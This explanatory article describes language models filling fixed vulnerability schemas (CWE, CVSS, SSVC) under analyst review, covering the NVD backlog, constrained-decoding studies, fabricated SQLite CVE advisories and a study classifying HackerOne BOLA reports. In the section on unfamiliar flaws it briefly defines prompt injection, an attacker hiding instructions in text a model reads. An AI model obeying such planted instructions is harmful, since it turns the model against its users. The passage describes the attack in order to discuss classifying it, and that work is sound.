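# Language models that fill in fixed vulnerability classification schemas, with analysts reviewing uncertain outputs

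## What do vulnerability records contain, and why are language models asked to fill them in?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker read, change or shut down something that should be out of reach. Since 1999 the security community has kept a public list of these flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each disclosed flaw its own identifier so that, for example, a vendor and a hospital's IT department can be sure they mean the same one. A defender learns very little from the identifier alone, so people attach structured information about which product has the flaw, what kind of mistake caused it, how severe it is and how soon to fix it.

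For most of the list's history, specialists read the reports and filled in those fields by hand. Reports now arrive faster than specialists can read them, and some organizations have begun to use language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, for part of the reading. In one arrangement, people define the fields and their permitted values in advance. The model reads a report and picks a value for every field, and an analyst checks the picks that seem doubtful and corrects the wrong ones. How well this can work depends a good deal on the fields, because some require judgment as well as careful reading.

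### One flaw, from report to record

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, is a convenient example because the original report by OpenSSL's developers was only a few lines long. The developers wrote that their code for a feature called the heartbeat lacked a bounds check, so anyone connected to a vulnerable machine could read up to 64 kilobytes of its memory. They also listed the affected versions and thanked Neel Mehta of Google for finding the problem.

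*CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how such a report is handled today. The person or organization that found the flaw contacts either MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the CVE list, or a CVE Numbering Authority, an outside organization (often a software vendor) allowed to assign identifiers such as CVE-2014-0160, the one for Heartbleed. The authority decides whether the flaw belongs on the list and whether it needs more than one identifier. Each entry's description must give the type of vulnerability, the vendor and the affected code.

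Within about an hour of publication, the entry also appears in NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Each record within the database's scope then goes through "enrichment", in which an analyst reads and tags the linked references and searches the web for other public information. The analyst then assigns a weakness category, adds severity values if nobody has supplied them, and writes a machine-readable statement of the affected products. A second experienced analyst checks the result before the NVD publishes it.

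The list of fields in such a record, together with the values that each field may take, is its *schema*.

### The weakness and severity fields

The weakness category comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of flaw that cause vulnerabilities. CWE is a *taxonomy*, a set of defined categories fixed before classification begins. The categories form a hierarchy. For example, Heartbleed's category in the NVD is CWE-125, "out-of-bounds read", which falls under CWE-119, a broader category for any operation outside the bounds of a memory buffer. NIST's analysts use a subset of the catalogue, the CWE-1003 view, which they drew up with MITRE's team.

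Because weakness categories form a hierarchy, an answer can be too broad without being wrong. The CVE Program's *CVE DQAF*, a draft framework for judging data quality, treats a weakness field as failing if it is absent, too vague to use, or incorrect. For Heartbleed, CWE-119 would be true but broader than necessary, while a category for database injection would be wrong. Anyone who scores a model's answers has to decide whether to penalize these two errors equally.

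Severity ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Version 3.1 has eight base fields.

| Base field | What it records | Permitted values | Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must get | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, High | Low |
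| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High | None |
| User Interaction | Whether a victim must do something | None, Required | None |
| Scope | Whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component's own security authority | Unchanged, Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | Loss of secrecy | None, Low, High | High |
| Integrity | Loss of trustworthiness of data | None, Low, High | None |
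| Availability | Loss of access to the service | None, Low, High | None |

The eight values form the CVSS vector. There are 2,592 possible vectors, and a published formula turns each into a score from 0 to 10. Heartbleed scores 7.5, which is rated High.

### Reading and judging

Some of this work is close to copying. The developers named the product and its versions, so an analyst only has to find the matching entry in a dictionary of product names, though that can still take a while. Filling in Attack Vector takes a small inference. If a connected client can carry out the attack, the attack works over a network.

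Confidentiality is harder to rate. Under version 3.1, an analyst should choose Low when the attacker obtains some restricted information but cannot control what it is. That fits Heartbleed fairly well, since the attacker gets whatever is in memory. But the analyst should choose High when even a partial disclosure has a direct and serious impact, and a web server's memory may hold passwords or the server's private encryption key. The NVD's value is High. Changing that one field to Low would have made the score 5.3, which is Medium. Under the different criteria of the older version 2, NIST's analysts chose the middle value, "Partial", for the same flaw, and it scored 5.0.

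To test a model on such fields, researchers compare its answers with a *reference label*, the value they treat as correct, which is usually the one already in a database. For Heartbleed, a model that answered Low would be marked wrong, even though there is an argument for that answer. In day-to-day use, an analyst's final decision on a disputed or uncertain value is an *adjudication*. An *override* is an adjudication that replaces the model's value.

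### Fields that set a deadline

A severity score does not tell a defender what to do on Monday morning. Karthik Swarnam of the security company ArmorCode made the point in comments that appear in TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database* (2026): a lower-severity flaw that faces the internet and that attackers are already using may be the greater immediate risk. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is an attempt to deal with this. It replaces the score with a decision tree, in which a few answers lead to a priority for action. In the version that Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* describes, the inputs are:

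- exploitation so far (none, public proof of concept, active)
- whether an attacker can automate the attack (no, yes)
- technical impact (partial, total)
- the effect on the organization's mission and on people's well-being (low, medium, high)

The outcomes are Track, Attend and Act.

A variant of the tree now has legal force. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which ties federal agencies' patching deadlines to four questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the definitions:

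- *In KEV*: is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities?
- *Publicly Exposed*: can untrusted parties reach the affected machine over a public network?
- *Automatable*: can attackers reliably automate reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery and exploitation?
- *Technical Impact*: does the attacker gain limited control or information (partial), or total control of the software or total disclosure of what is on the system (total)?

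In the mildest outcome, an agency can wait until the machine's next scheduled upgrade to fix the flaw. In the harshest, the agency has three days to fix it and must also run a forensic check for intruders. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these timelines, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

A model that reads a vulnerability report can contribute to only two of the four answers, Automatable and Technical Impact. KEV status is a lookup, and exposure is a fact about a particular network that no vulnerability report contains. Automatable and Technical Impact both need judgment, and a mistake in either can change the outcome. In CERT/CC's table, switching Technical Impact from partial to total changes the outcome for five of the eight combinations of the other three answers, and switching Automatable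 changes it for six of eight. Heartbleed on a public web server would get three days if an analyst called its impact partial, and the forensic investigation as well if the analyst called it total. That choice raises the confidentiality argument again.

Sources disagree about how many of these answers CISA supplies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) says the agency publishes KEV status, exploit automation and technical impact "for every CVE ID". VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reports that 45.8% of CVEs have SSVC values from CISA, and offers its own automatically generated values, with 90% coverage, to fill the gap. VulnCheck has an obvious interest in a low figure, but its figure is more specific than CISA's general assurance. Agencies that find a value missing have to work it out themselves or buy it.

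### Why people could not keep up

The CVE list grew by 6,457 records in 2016, when 24 organizations, called numbering authorities, could assign identifiers. In 2020 it grew by 18,375 records, and there were 144 authorities, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Workshop Presentations Fall 2023* (2023). The number of authorities passed 460 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025). Spreading the work kept identifiers flowing, with volunteer authorities producing none of the records in 2016 and 77% in the first part of 2023. It also meant that hundreds of organizations were writing the descriptions that everyone downstream relied on, while enrichment stayed largely with one team at NIST.

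That team fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that its backlog grew from about 13,000 vulnerabilities in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025, as TechInformed reported. An estimated 80% of the processing time went to severity scoring, which needs judgment, and product statements, which mostly involve matching names and versions.

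On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability record (NIST, 2026). Its analysts had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not keep up with submissions. NIST reported that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and newspapers and other agencies have repeated the figure. It may be a mistake, although the backlog is real either way. Published records rose from 18,375 in 2020 to roughly 48,000 in 2025, about 2.6 times as many, which is an increase of only about 160%. NIST was counting submissions rather than published records, but 263% is close enough to this ratio to suggest that someone reported a ratio as a percentage increase.

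Under the new rules, NIST gives priority to flaws in the KEV catalogue, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software", a category defined by executive order that includes programs running with elevated privileges. Everything else still gets a page in the database, labelled "Lowest Priority", and users can request enrichment by email. NIST moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

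NIST also stopped routinely scoring the severity of flaws that the numbering authority had already scored. This avoids duplicate work but makes models harder to test, because comparing two independent scores for the same flaw shows how far competent people disagree, and most new records will now have only one.

The inspector general had projected more than 60,000 new vulnerabilities for 2026. *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026) reported over 67,000 by 18 September and a forecast of 96,000 for the full year. On 18 November, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the count had passed 100,000, exceeding that forecast too. These figures imply that new records arrived about twice as fast in the autumn as in the preceding months.

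### What NIST and CISA have done about it

On 12 August 2026, NIST published a request for information on modernizing the database. Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026) reported that the request contains 30 questions and that NIST wants a "continuous, contextual, and automated" system. Among other things, NIST asked which parts of vulnerability management AI can automate and which should stay under human review. It also asked whether the present identifiers, product names and scoring systems are good enough for the purpose, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). Comments closed on 13 October. NIST did not set a date for acting on them or commit to a particular design.

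NIST had already begun work on an AI agent workflow to help with enrichment, before it had the answers. It announced this in *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), a notice for an event on 17 September, and promised early results from the workflow's use at the database. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as web search.

CISA's changes concern the earlier stages. In September it began moving to VINCE-NT, a more automated platform for coordinating vulnerability reports (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). On 23 September it published a white paper on the quality of CVE data, covering governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of the records. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, collected lukewarm reactions from people who work with the data. Tom Alrich,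 who leads a working group on software identifiers, objected that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable product identifier and that the plan would not change this. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that many of the quality measures CISA proposes "can be measured today, but simply aren't shared publicly". Until CISA publishes these measurements, outsiders have no official baseline for the quality of records filled in by people, which makes a model's error rate hard to interpret.

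## How does completing a schema differ from open-ended classification?

Suppose that a company running a booking website for clinics receives this (invented) report from a patient:

> My confirmation link ends in "appointment=4417". I changed the number to 4418 and saw another patient's name, appointment time and reason for the visit. I wasn't logged in. I couldn't change anything.

In *open-ended classification*, the language model may name or define the categories itself. If asked three times what kind of flaw the same vulnerability is, it might answer "insecure appointment link", "patient data leak" and "missing access control". All three are reasonable, but a program that counts flaws by name would count three different kinds.

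The company could instead give the model a short list of weakness categories:

- CWE-89, SQL injection
- CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information
- CWE-639, authorization bypass through a user-controlled key
- CWE-862, missing authorization

When the model answers "CWE-639", the company can count this report together with others like it. But the label leaves out how serious the flaw is. It is also hard to justify choosing CWE-639 over CWE-200 or CWE-862, which describe the report accurately too.

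In *schema completion*, the model fills in every field of a schema from the text, using only the permitted values and following written criteria. The term follows *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), a study of bug reports that used a model in this way. For the booking website, the output might look like this:

| Field | Value | Criterion that the model applied |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | CWE-639 | Changing an identifier gives access to someone else's record |
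| Attack Vector | Network | The attack works over the internet |
| Attack Complexity | Low | The attack works every time |
| Privileges Required | None | The attacker needs no login |
| User Interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Scope | Unchanged | The damage stays within the booking system |
| Confidentiality | High | The disclosed information has a direct, serious impact |
| Integrity | None | The attacker cannot change data |
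| Availability | None | The site keeps working |
| Affected version | Unknown | The report gives no version |

### What the written criteria contain

A category definition gives the conditions for using the category. An exclusion rule removes cases that look similar but don't belong, such as pages that the clinic meant to be public. A boundary ruling settles which of two neighbouring categories to use when both fit. For example, the company might rule that CWE-639 takes precedence over CWE-862 whenever changing an identifier was enough to reach the record. Without that ruling, two careful readers could both read the definitions correctly and still choose different categories.

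A model given only a list of labels can do little better than guessing. In *Can Open Large Language Models Catch Vulnerabilities?*, Lopes, Gasiba and colleagues gave three open models (Llama 3, Codestral and DeepSeek R1) 800 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and a list of eight CWE identifiers. They told the models to pick one "even if the match is approximate". The models never answered with a category outside the list, but they were right only 16% to 17% of the time, compared with 12.5% for picking at random.

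Finding a flaw in raw code is harder than reading a report about it, and newer models would probably do better. But the list of labels probably also made the task harder. It contained CWE-119, the broad category for memory-buffer errors, alongside two of its own subcategories, CWE-125 (out-of-bounds read) and CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write), and the prompt had no rule for choosing among them. None of the models ever picked CWE-787, though it was the reference label for 100 of the 800 pieces of code.

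The networking company Cisco maintains a catalogue of threats to AI systems and wants a specification of more than 300 lines for every technique in it. Each specification lists the elements that must be present and includes a decision flowchart, boundary rulings, worked examples and past decisions on edge cases. An AI model drafts the specification, an expert decides what the category should mean, and the classifying model rereads the whole text for every item.

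Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested this approach on harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Two leading models disagreed on up to 66 of every 1,000 conversations when given a paragraph-long definition, but on fewer than 3 when given the long specification. On another set of conversations, three models reached unanimous answers more often than three people who had read the same document. Cisco's explanation is that people cannot keep 300 lines in mind and fall back on intuition.

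These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Two models that called every conversation harmless would always agree, even when both were wrong. When two models read the same specification and reach different answers, Cisco looks for the ambiguous sentence responsible and rewrites it.

Cisco also splits what would normally be one label into two fields. For harassment, an "intent" field records whether the user tried to harass someone, and a "content" field records whether harassing material appeared. If a user tries and the chatbot refuses, intent is positive and content is negative, a difference that a single "harassment" label would not record.

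A schema also needs a value for information the text leaves out. The booking report gives no version number, and a model that could not answer "Unknown" would have to make one up. The CVSS base fields have no "Unknown" value, so anyone who uses a model to fill them in must either add one, which leaves some records without a score, or accept guesses.

A model that has the option to answer "no flaw" may still report a flaw where none is known. Lopes and colleagues also gave their models this option for 100 pieces of code with no known flaw, and the models reported a flaw in 58% to 75% of the pieces.

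### Restricting what the model can write

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one, usually one of the most likely. In constrained decoding, the program first rules out every token that would break the permitted format, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

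Suppose a model reading the booking report gives these probabilities for the Confidentiality field: Medium 50%, High 30%, Low 15%, None 5%. Medium is not a permitted value, so the program removes it and doubles the other probabilities, which raises High to 60%. The answer is certain to be valid, but the 60% is misleading because the schema did not allow the value the model rated most probable.

*The Silent Vote* (Badhe, Tiwari and Shah, 2026) calls this distortion renormalization bias. To reduce it, the researchers credit each permitted label with the probability of words close to it in meaning. They tested this on two small models. On Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, the average gap between one model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 57 percentage points to 7. Emotion labels have many near-synonyms, so the effect on a severity field may well be smaller.

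Labels of several words cause a different problem, because the program usually checks one token at a time. Suppose the model is about to write "Improper access to appointments", which is not on the list. The program allows "Improper" because CWE-20 is "Improper Input Validation". The model can then only continue along a permitted label, and it may end up with input validation, which it was unlikely to choose at the outset. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this effect, in which a likely first word commits the model to an unlikely ending.

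Studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether restricting a model to valid labels makes its answers less accurate, partly because they measured different things. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) reports the test closest to schema completion, which used five classification tasks with between 3 and 151 labels, such as identifying what a bank customer wants. Averaged over nine open models, accuracy was 72.3% with restricted decoding and 72.4% without. The models seldom wrote invalid labels even without restriction, so it had few errors to prevent. Replacing the labels with single letters lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points, which suggests that a model should write category names rather than arbitrary codes.

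Models lose more accuracy when they have to work through a problem inside the required format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for structured output, such as JSON (a standard text format for labelled fields), lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format during decoding lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. The open models recovered most of their lost accuracy when they reasoned freely first and formatted the answer afterwards.

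*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. On 200 school mathematics problems, asking for JSON did little harm, but enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points on one model, 4.4 on another and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that restricting a model to permitted tokens cannot make the correct answer less likely when the prompt, the format and the model's preceding reasoning are held fixed. Let p be the probability of the correct answer under free decoding. Let Z be the share of probability that the permitted tokens hold, multiplied over all the steps of that answer. Under restriction, the correct answer has probability p/Z, which is at least p because Z is never more than 1. In the paper's experiments with mathematics and letter puzzles, restricted decoding matched or beat free decoding whenever the prompt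 and format were the same.

The large losses elsewhere may therefore come from forcing the model to reason in a fixed format. If so, it makes sense for vulnerability records to let the model reason in ordinary prose and restrict only the final values. None of these experiments used vulnerability reports, so this is an extrapolation.

The proof also requires the correct answer to be among the permitted ones. If the right weakness category is missing from the list, the model cannot answer correctly. Accuracy figures can also hide the harm restriction does. In the "Improper" example, the free and restricted answers would both count as wrong, but an analyst can spot an invalid label at a glance, while "Improper Input Validation" looks like any other entry.

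### Letting a formula compute the score

The completed record for the booking website has no severity score because FIRST's formula computes the score from the eight base fields. This is better than having the model supply it, since models sometimes make arithmetic mistakes.

For the booking report, as for Heartbleed, the vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N. Each pair gives the initials of a field and the initial of its value. FIRST assigns a number to every value. Network is 0.85, Low complexity is 0.77, and None is 0.85 for both Privileges Required and User Interaction. For the three impact fields, High is 0.56, Low is 0.22 and None is 0. When Scope is Unchanged, the formula is:

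- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to the next tenth, with a maximum of 10 (or 0 if there is no impact)

Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.887. The rest of the score depends on Confidentiality. Someone could argue for Low because the attacker sees only three facts about each patient.

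| | Confidentiality High | Confidentiality Low |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 | 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412 |
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 3.887 |
| Sum | 7.482 | 5.299 |
| Score | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Rating | High | Medium |

When Scope is Changed, the impact formula is different and the sum is 8% larger before rounding.

FIRST's experts sorted real flaws into severity levels, and a team of mathematicians fitted an equation to their judgments. Constants such as 6.42 come from that fit, not from a theory of risk. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) later collected rankings from twelve of FIRST's experts to see how well the equation matched their opinion. They compared its scores with the nearest set of scores that fitted the combined rankings, and found an average difference of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40. So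 the formula reflects expert opinion fairly faithfully, and everyone who fills in the fields the same way gets the same score.

With this division of work, an analyst who thinks 7.5 is too high can check the Confidentiality value against the report and the criterion for that field. If the model gave only the score, the analyst wouldn't know which judgment to check.

It also means that comparing scores is a poor way to check a model. The 2,592 vectors share only 101 possible scores, and the formula weights the three impact fields equally. A flaw that lets an attacker shut down a server but not read any data also scores 7.5 if the other fields are the same. A model that mistook the data leak for a shutdown would still produce the right score, despite getting two fields wrong.

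### Making room for unfamiliar flaws

The strongest reason to use fixed categories is that they make records comparable. In early trials with a wider choice of CWE categories, Lopes and colleagues found that models often gave inconsistent answers for the same piece of code, so they cut the list to eight. Letting models name their own categories would make the inconsistency worse. A decision tree such as SSVC has no branch for "insecure appointment link", and nobody can compute an error rate for a field if every answer is a new phrase.

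The drawback of a fixed schema is that it hides new kinds of flaw in old categories. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, had no CWE category of its own until late 2024. Before then, a model with a fixed list would probably have classified such reports as an older type of injection, and the yearly counts would have shown nothing unusual. A model that could name categories freely might have used a dozen different names, but an analyst reading them would have noticed a new kind of flaw.

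One compromise is to keep the fixed list and collect the cases that don't fit:

1. The model chooses "Unclassified" and describes the flaw in its own words.
2. An analyst reads the collected descriptions and groups those that seem to have the same cause.
3. If a group is common or serious enough, the analyst adds a category, with a definition and boundary rulings against its neighbours.
4. The model goes through older records again, since some of them may belong in the new category.

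Skipping the last step makes trends unreliable, because a new category would seem to first occur on the day the analyst created it. The process is weakest at the start, however, because if the model assigns a poorly matching category instead of "Unclassified", the analyst never sees the case. The results on flawless code suggest that this could happen often.

One reason to keep a person in charge of the grouping is that models tend to rationalize their own output. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) therefore did not leave the sorting to a model in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, where they built a taxonomy of the mistakes that models make in analysing cyber threats, with three main categories and fifteen subtypes.

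Another compromise is to let the model write its own label and then match it to the official list. A separate program converts the model's label and every official one into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the closest official label. This takes little compute, and the model doesn't have to read hundreds of categories each time. But unless someone sets a minimum similarity, the program will pick a label even when none fits. It also doesn't use rulings on the boundaries between categories, so it can confuse separate CWE categories with similar names, such as "missing authorization" and "incorrect authorization".

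### Complete records of flaws that don't exist

Every check so far concerns the step from report to record. None of them would reveal that the report was false.

In late July 2026, someone published a batch of vulnerability advisories in a new GitHub repository, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database library. The flaws had CVE identifiers, and many had high severity scores. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, Berger (2026) investigated the advisories for the security company JFrog and concluded that 54 of the 55 from the same GitHub account were fabricated. The remaining one described a real bug.

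Berger closely examined six of the SQLite entries, which had scores from 7.5 to 9.8. One described an error in a function that did not yet exist in the version it named. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that was 2,706 lines long. Berger also ran the attack code from the advisories against real copies of SQLite, and nothing crashed.

The evidence that the flaws were fictitious is very strong, but it is less certain that an AI wrote the advisories, because Berger relied on GPTZero, a program that estimates whether text is machine-written, and such programs make mistakes.

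The NVD rated the entries critical, as did CISA in its own enrichment, according to Berger, while the software company Red Hat at first gave one of them a score of 10.0. On 29 July, SQLite's creator, Hipp (2026), complained in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE apparently accepts a CVE from anybody without validation but demands validation before removing one. The next day MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch, as Coopersmith (2026) reported in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*.

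A model could have correctly completed a schema from one of these advisories. The text described a use-after-free memory error, so CWE-416, the category for that error, would have been the correct reading. A researcher who graded the model against the NVD's values might have given it a perfect score.

Some of the warning signs that Berger lists could become separate fields in the schema, such as whether the vendor has confirmed the flaw, whether the advisory links to a specific code change, and whether the function it names exists in that version. A program with access to the source code can check the last of these. Models may also be able to help if asked to check the report itself. The Linux company SUSE told Hipp that it had run many of the entries through Anthropic's model Claude, which concluded that they were fabricated.

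## How did one study classify bug reports this way, and what did it find?

The fabricated SQLite advisories spread because nobody first checked them with SQLite's developers. Reports on HackerOne, where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their products, have usually passed that check, because the company's security staff confirm a flaw before the report becomes public. In May 2026, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs used 200 of these reports for *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild*, in which a language model did most of the classifying under written criteria.

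Broken object level authorization (BOLA) is a flaw in which a server does not check whether a user is allowed to access an object, such as an invoice or a message. The clinic's booking website had this flaw, so changing 4417 to 4418 brought up a stranger's appointment. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, ranked BOLA first among risks to APIs (the interfaces through which programs request data from a server) in both 2019 and 2023. But most writing on BOLA consisted of definitions and single examples, and Kaur wanted to count what attackers do in practice.

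BOLA is similar to broken function level authorization, in which a user can call a function they should not have access to at all. A clinic's website has a function-level flaw if a patient can reach the staff-only page for deleting accounts, and an object-level flaw if a patient can use the ordinary cancellation request to cancel somebody else's appointment.

### Six families

Kaur divides BOLA into six families.

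| Family | What the attacker does | Example | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-Level Object | Changes, deletes or triggers something of another user's | Deleting a Mozilla user's account by sending that user's email address | 35 (41.7%) |
| Direct Object Reference | Reads another user's object with a known or guessable identifier | Reading a Nextcloud user's travel destination and phone number | 31 (36.9%) |
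| Tenant Isolation | Crosses from one organization's data into another's | Reading any organization's private bug reports on HackerOne itself | 7 (8.3%) |
| Workflow-Context | Takes advantage of an object's state, such as archived or deleted | Reading a removed customer's personal details on Shopify | 5 (6.0%) |
| Chained Disclosure | Collects identifiers in one step and uses them in another | Obtaining 2,000 document identifiers from a US Department of Defense system, then downloading the files | 4 (4.8%) |
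| Object Rebinding | Alters the field that records who owns the object | Naming a victim as the sender of a transfer in Cosmos, a blockchain toolkit | 2 (2.4%) |

Each report goes into the family that best explains why the authorization check failed. Action-Level Object fits this rule awkwardly, because it depends on what the attacker did rather than why the server allowed it. A report of an attacker deleting another company's file could go there or under Tenant Isolation. The totals suggest this overlap, because a separate field for the type of action lists 39 reports that involve changing, deleting or triggering something, so at least four of them must belong to other families.

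The booking report belongs under Direct Object Reference because the patient could read the other appointment but not change it. If the patient had also managed to cancel it, someone would have had to decide whether reading or cancelling was the primary action.

### The pilot, the model and the overrides

Kaur began by classifying 16 reports by hand against a draft of the taxonomy. This turned up four problems:

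- The draft limited Direct Object Reference to sequential numbers. The final definition accepts any type of identifier.
- Workflow-Context took in too many reports. It now requires that the object's state made the attack possible.
- No rule excluded function-level flaws, so Kaur added one.
- The confidence levels had no definitions, so Kaur wrote those too.

A model would probably have run into the same problems and settled them differently from one report to the next. But sixteen reports are too few to test the rare families. If Kaur had drawn them at random from the 84 reports that ended up in scope, the sample would have had about a 65% chance of including no Object Rebinding cases.

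Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then applied the corrected definitions. Its prompt contained the six families, the inclusion and exclusion rules and the confidence criteria. The model was not used to design the taxonomy. A completed record for the booking report might give the family as Direct Object Reference, the action as "read", the identifier format as "sequential integer" and the direction as "horizontal", meaning the victim was another ordinary user, not an administrator. The model also wrote a rationale for each decision.

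People could override the model at two points. After an initial filter, they reviewed about 20 to 25 low-confidence model decisions and recorded a reason for each override. After classification, they reviewed flagged records, low-confidence records, reports that seemed in scope but had no family, and reports that the model and a person had classified differently. When a low-confidence report lacked detail, Kaur looked for a write-up the finder had published elsewhere and used it to reclassify the report.

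The filter rejected 78 reports. People reviewed at most 25 of those rejections, so the model alone decided at least 53. The filter also seems to have used less than the full text, because Kaur describes fetching the complete reports only for those that passed. A report rejected as too vague may have had the missing detail in the text the filter didn't use.

Kaur writes that every intervention was recorded, but the paper doesn't report how many overrides people made at either point. The counts may be in the public GitHub repository that the paper lists for the prompt, the data and the model's rationales. However, the repository does not appear in a web search, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the project can check.

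### Where the 200 reports went

The 200 candidates were the most upvoted HackerOne reports from January 2021 to January 2026 tagged "Improper Access Control" or "IDOR". IDOR stands for insecure direct object reference, an older name for changing an identifier to reach someone else's data. Upvotes favour reports that other researchers found interesting, so the candidates are not a random sample of BOLA flaws, or even of those reported on HackerOne.

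To pass the filter, a report had to refer to a specific object, contain evidence that the attacker reached someone else's object, and give at least one technical detail.

| Stage | Reports remaining | Reports lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 200 | |
| Passed the filter | 122 | 78 rejected |
| Classified | 107 | 15, with no explanation |
| In scope | 84 | 23 labelled "Unclassified" |

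Kaur does not explain what happened to the 15 reports between the second and third stages. Missing full text is probably not the reason, because the study's procedure was to label a report "Unclassified" if it returned only an acknowledgment or a link, and the 107 reports already include the 23 Unclassified ones. Some of the 15 may have been duplicates, or reviewers may have removed them when checking the filter's decisions.

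The 15 missing reports have a limited effect on the overall result. Of the classified reports, 78.5% were in scope. If none of the missing reports were BOLA, 69% of the reports that passed the filter (84 of 122) would be in scope, and if all of them were, 81% (99 of 122) would be. They could affect the ranking of the families more, since 15 reports is almost four times the difference between the two largest families.

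The reasons for rejection contain a smaller discrepancy, which does not affect the figure of 84. In the methods section, Kaur lists roughly 35 reports of a different kind of flaw, 15 of login bypasses that did not involve a particular object, 10 of users abusing only their own resources, 6 that were too vague, and 12 about misconfiguration or disclosure, for a total of 78. In the results section, the first three figures are the same, but vague reports and misconfigurations together come to 13 instead of 18. Perhaps five disclosure cases did not fit the narrower wording there, or one of the figures was left over from an earlier draft.

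Only 42% of the tagged reports were classified as in-scope BOLA, and Kaur concludes that counting tags greatly overstates how common the flaw is. That is probably right, since about 35 reports described something else, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page. But some of the other 58% may also have been BOLA, because the filter rejected some reports only for being vague, and "Unclassified" covers reports with too little evidence to tell as well as those that broke an exclusion rule.

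### Confidence in the evidence

Each record has a confidence level of High, Medium or Low. It would be natural to assume that the model was less likely to be right about the Low ones, but the definitions concern something else:

- *High*: the report confirms access to another user's object and gives either the address of the request or an example of it.
- *Medium*: access to another user's object is evident, but one technical detail is missing.
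- *Low*: the report implies such access without confirming it.

These levels describe how well the report documents the flaw. CVSS has a similar optional field, Report Confidence, which records how far a flaw has been confirmed, for example by the vendor. *CVE-LLM* (Ghosh, Farri and colleagues, 2024) used that field as one input to a model that assesses flaws in medical devices. The field does not measure the model's own reliability.

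The difference matters because Kaur used the levels to decide which outputs people should review. A report that says only that attackers can delete any user's comments, with no request or proof, would get Low, even though the flaw, if real, clearly belongs to the Action-Level family. A thorough report with screenshots and full requests, showing that the attacker can both read and edit another user's profile, would get High, although two careful readers might put it in different families. A review of Low-confidence records would catch the first report and miss the second.

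Evidence-based levels are still useful for judging the data. Of the 84 in-scope records, 42 are High, 21 are Medium and 21 are Low, even after the human review and the search for extra write-ups. An analyst who corrects a wrong value still can't supply proof missing from the original report. The paper calls all 84 records "confirmed", yet by its own definition a quarter of them are cases in which access to another user's object is unconfirmed. These cases also seem to conflict with the filter, which was supposed to require evidence of such access.

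Kaur acknowledges that excluding the Low records would leave a more trustworthy set of 63, but does not give the family counts for that set. Excluding them would also lower the in-scope share of the original 200 from 42% to 31.5%.

### The check on 20 reports

To check how reliably the model assigned families, Kaur classified 20 reports without looking at its answers. Kaur's classifications matched the model's on 17 of the 20 (85%).

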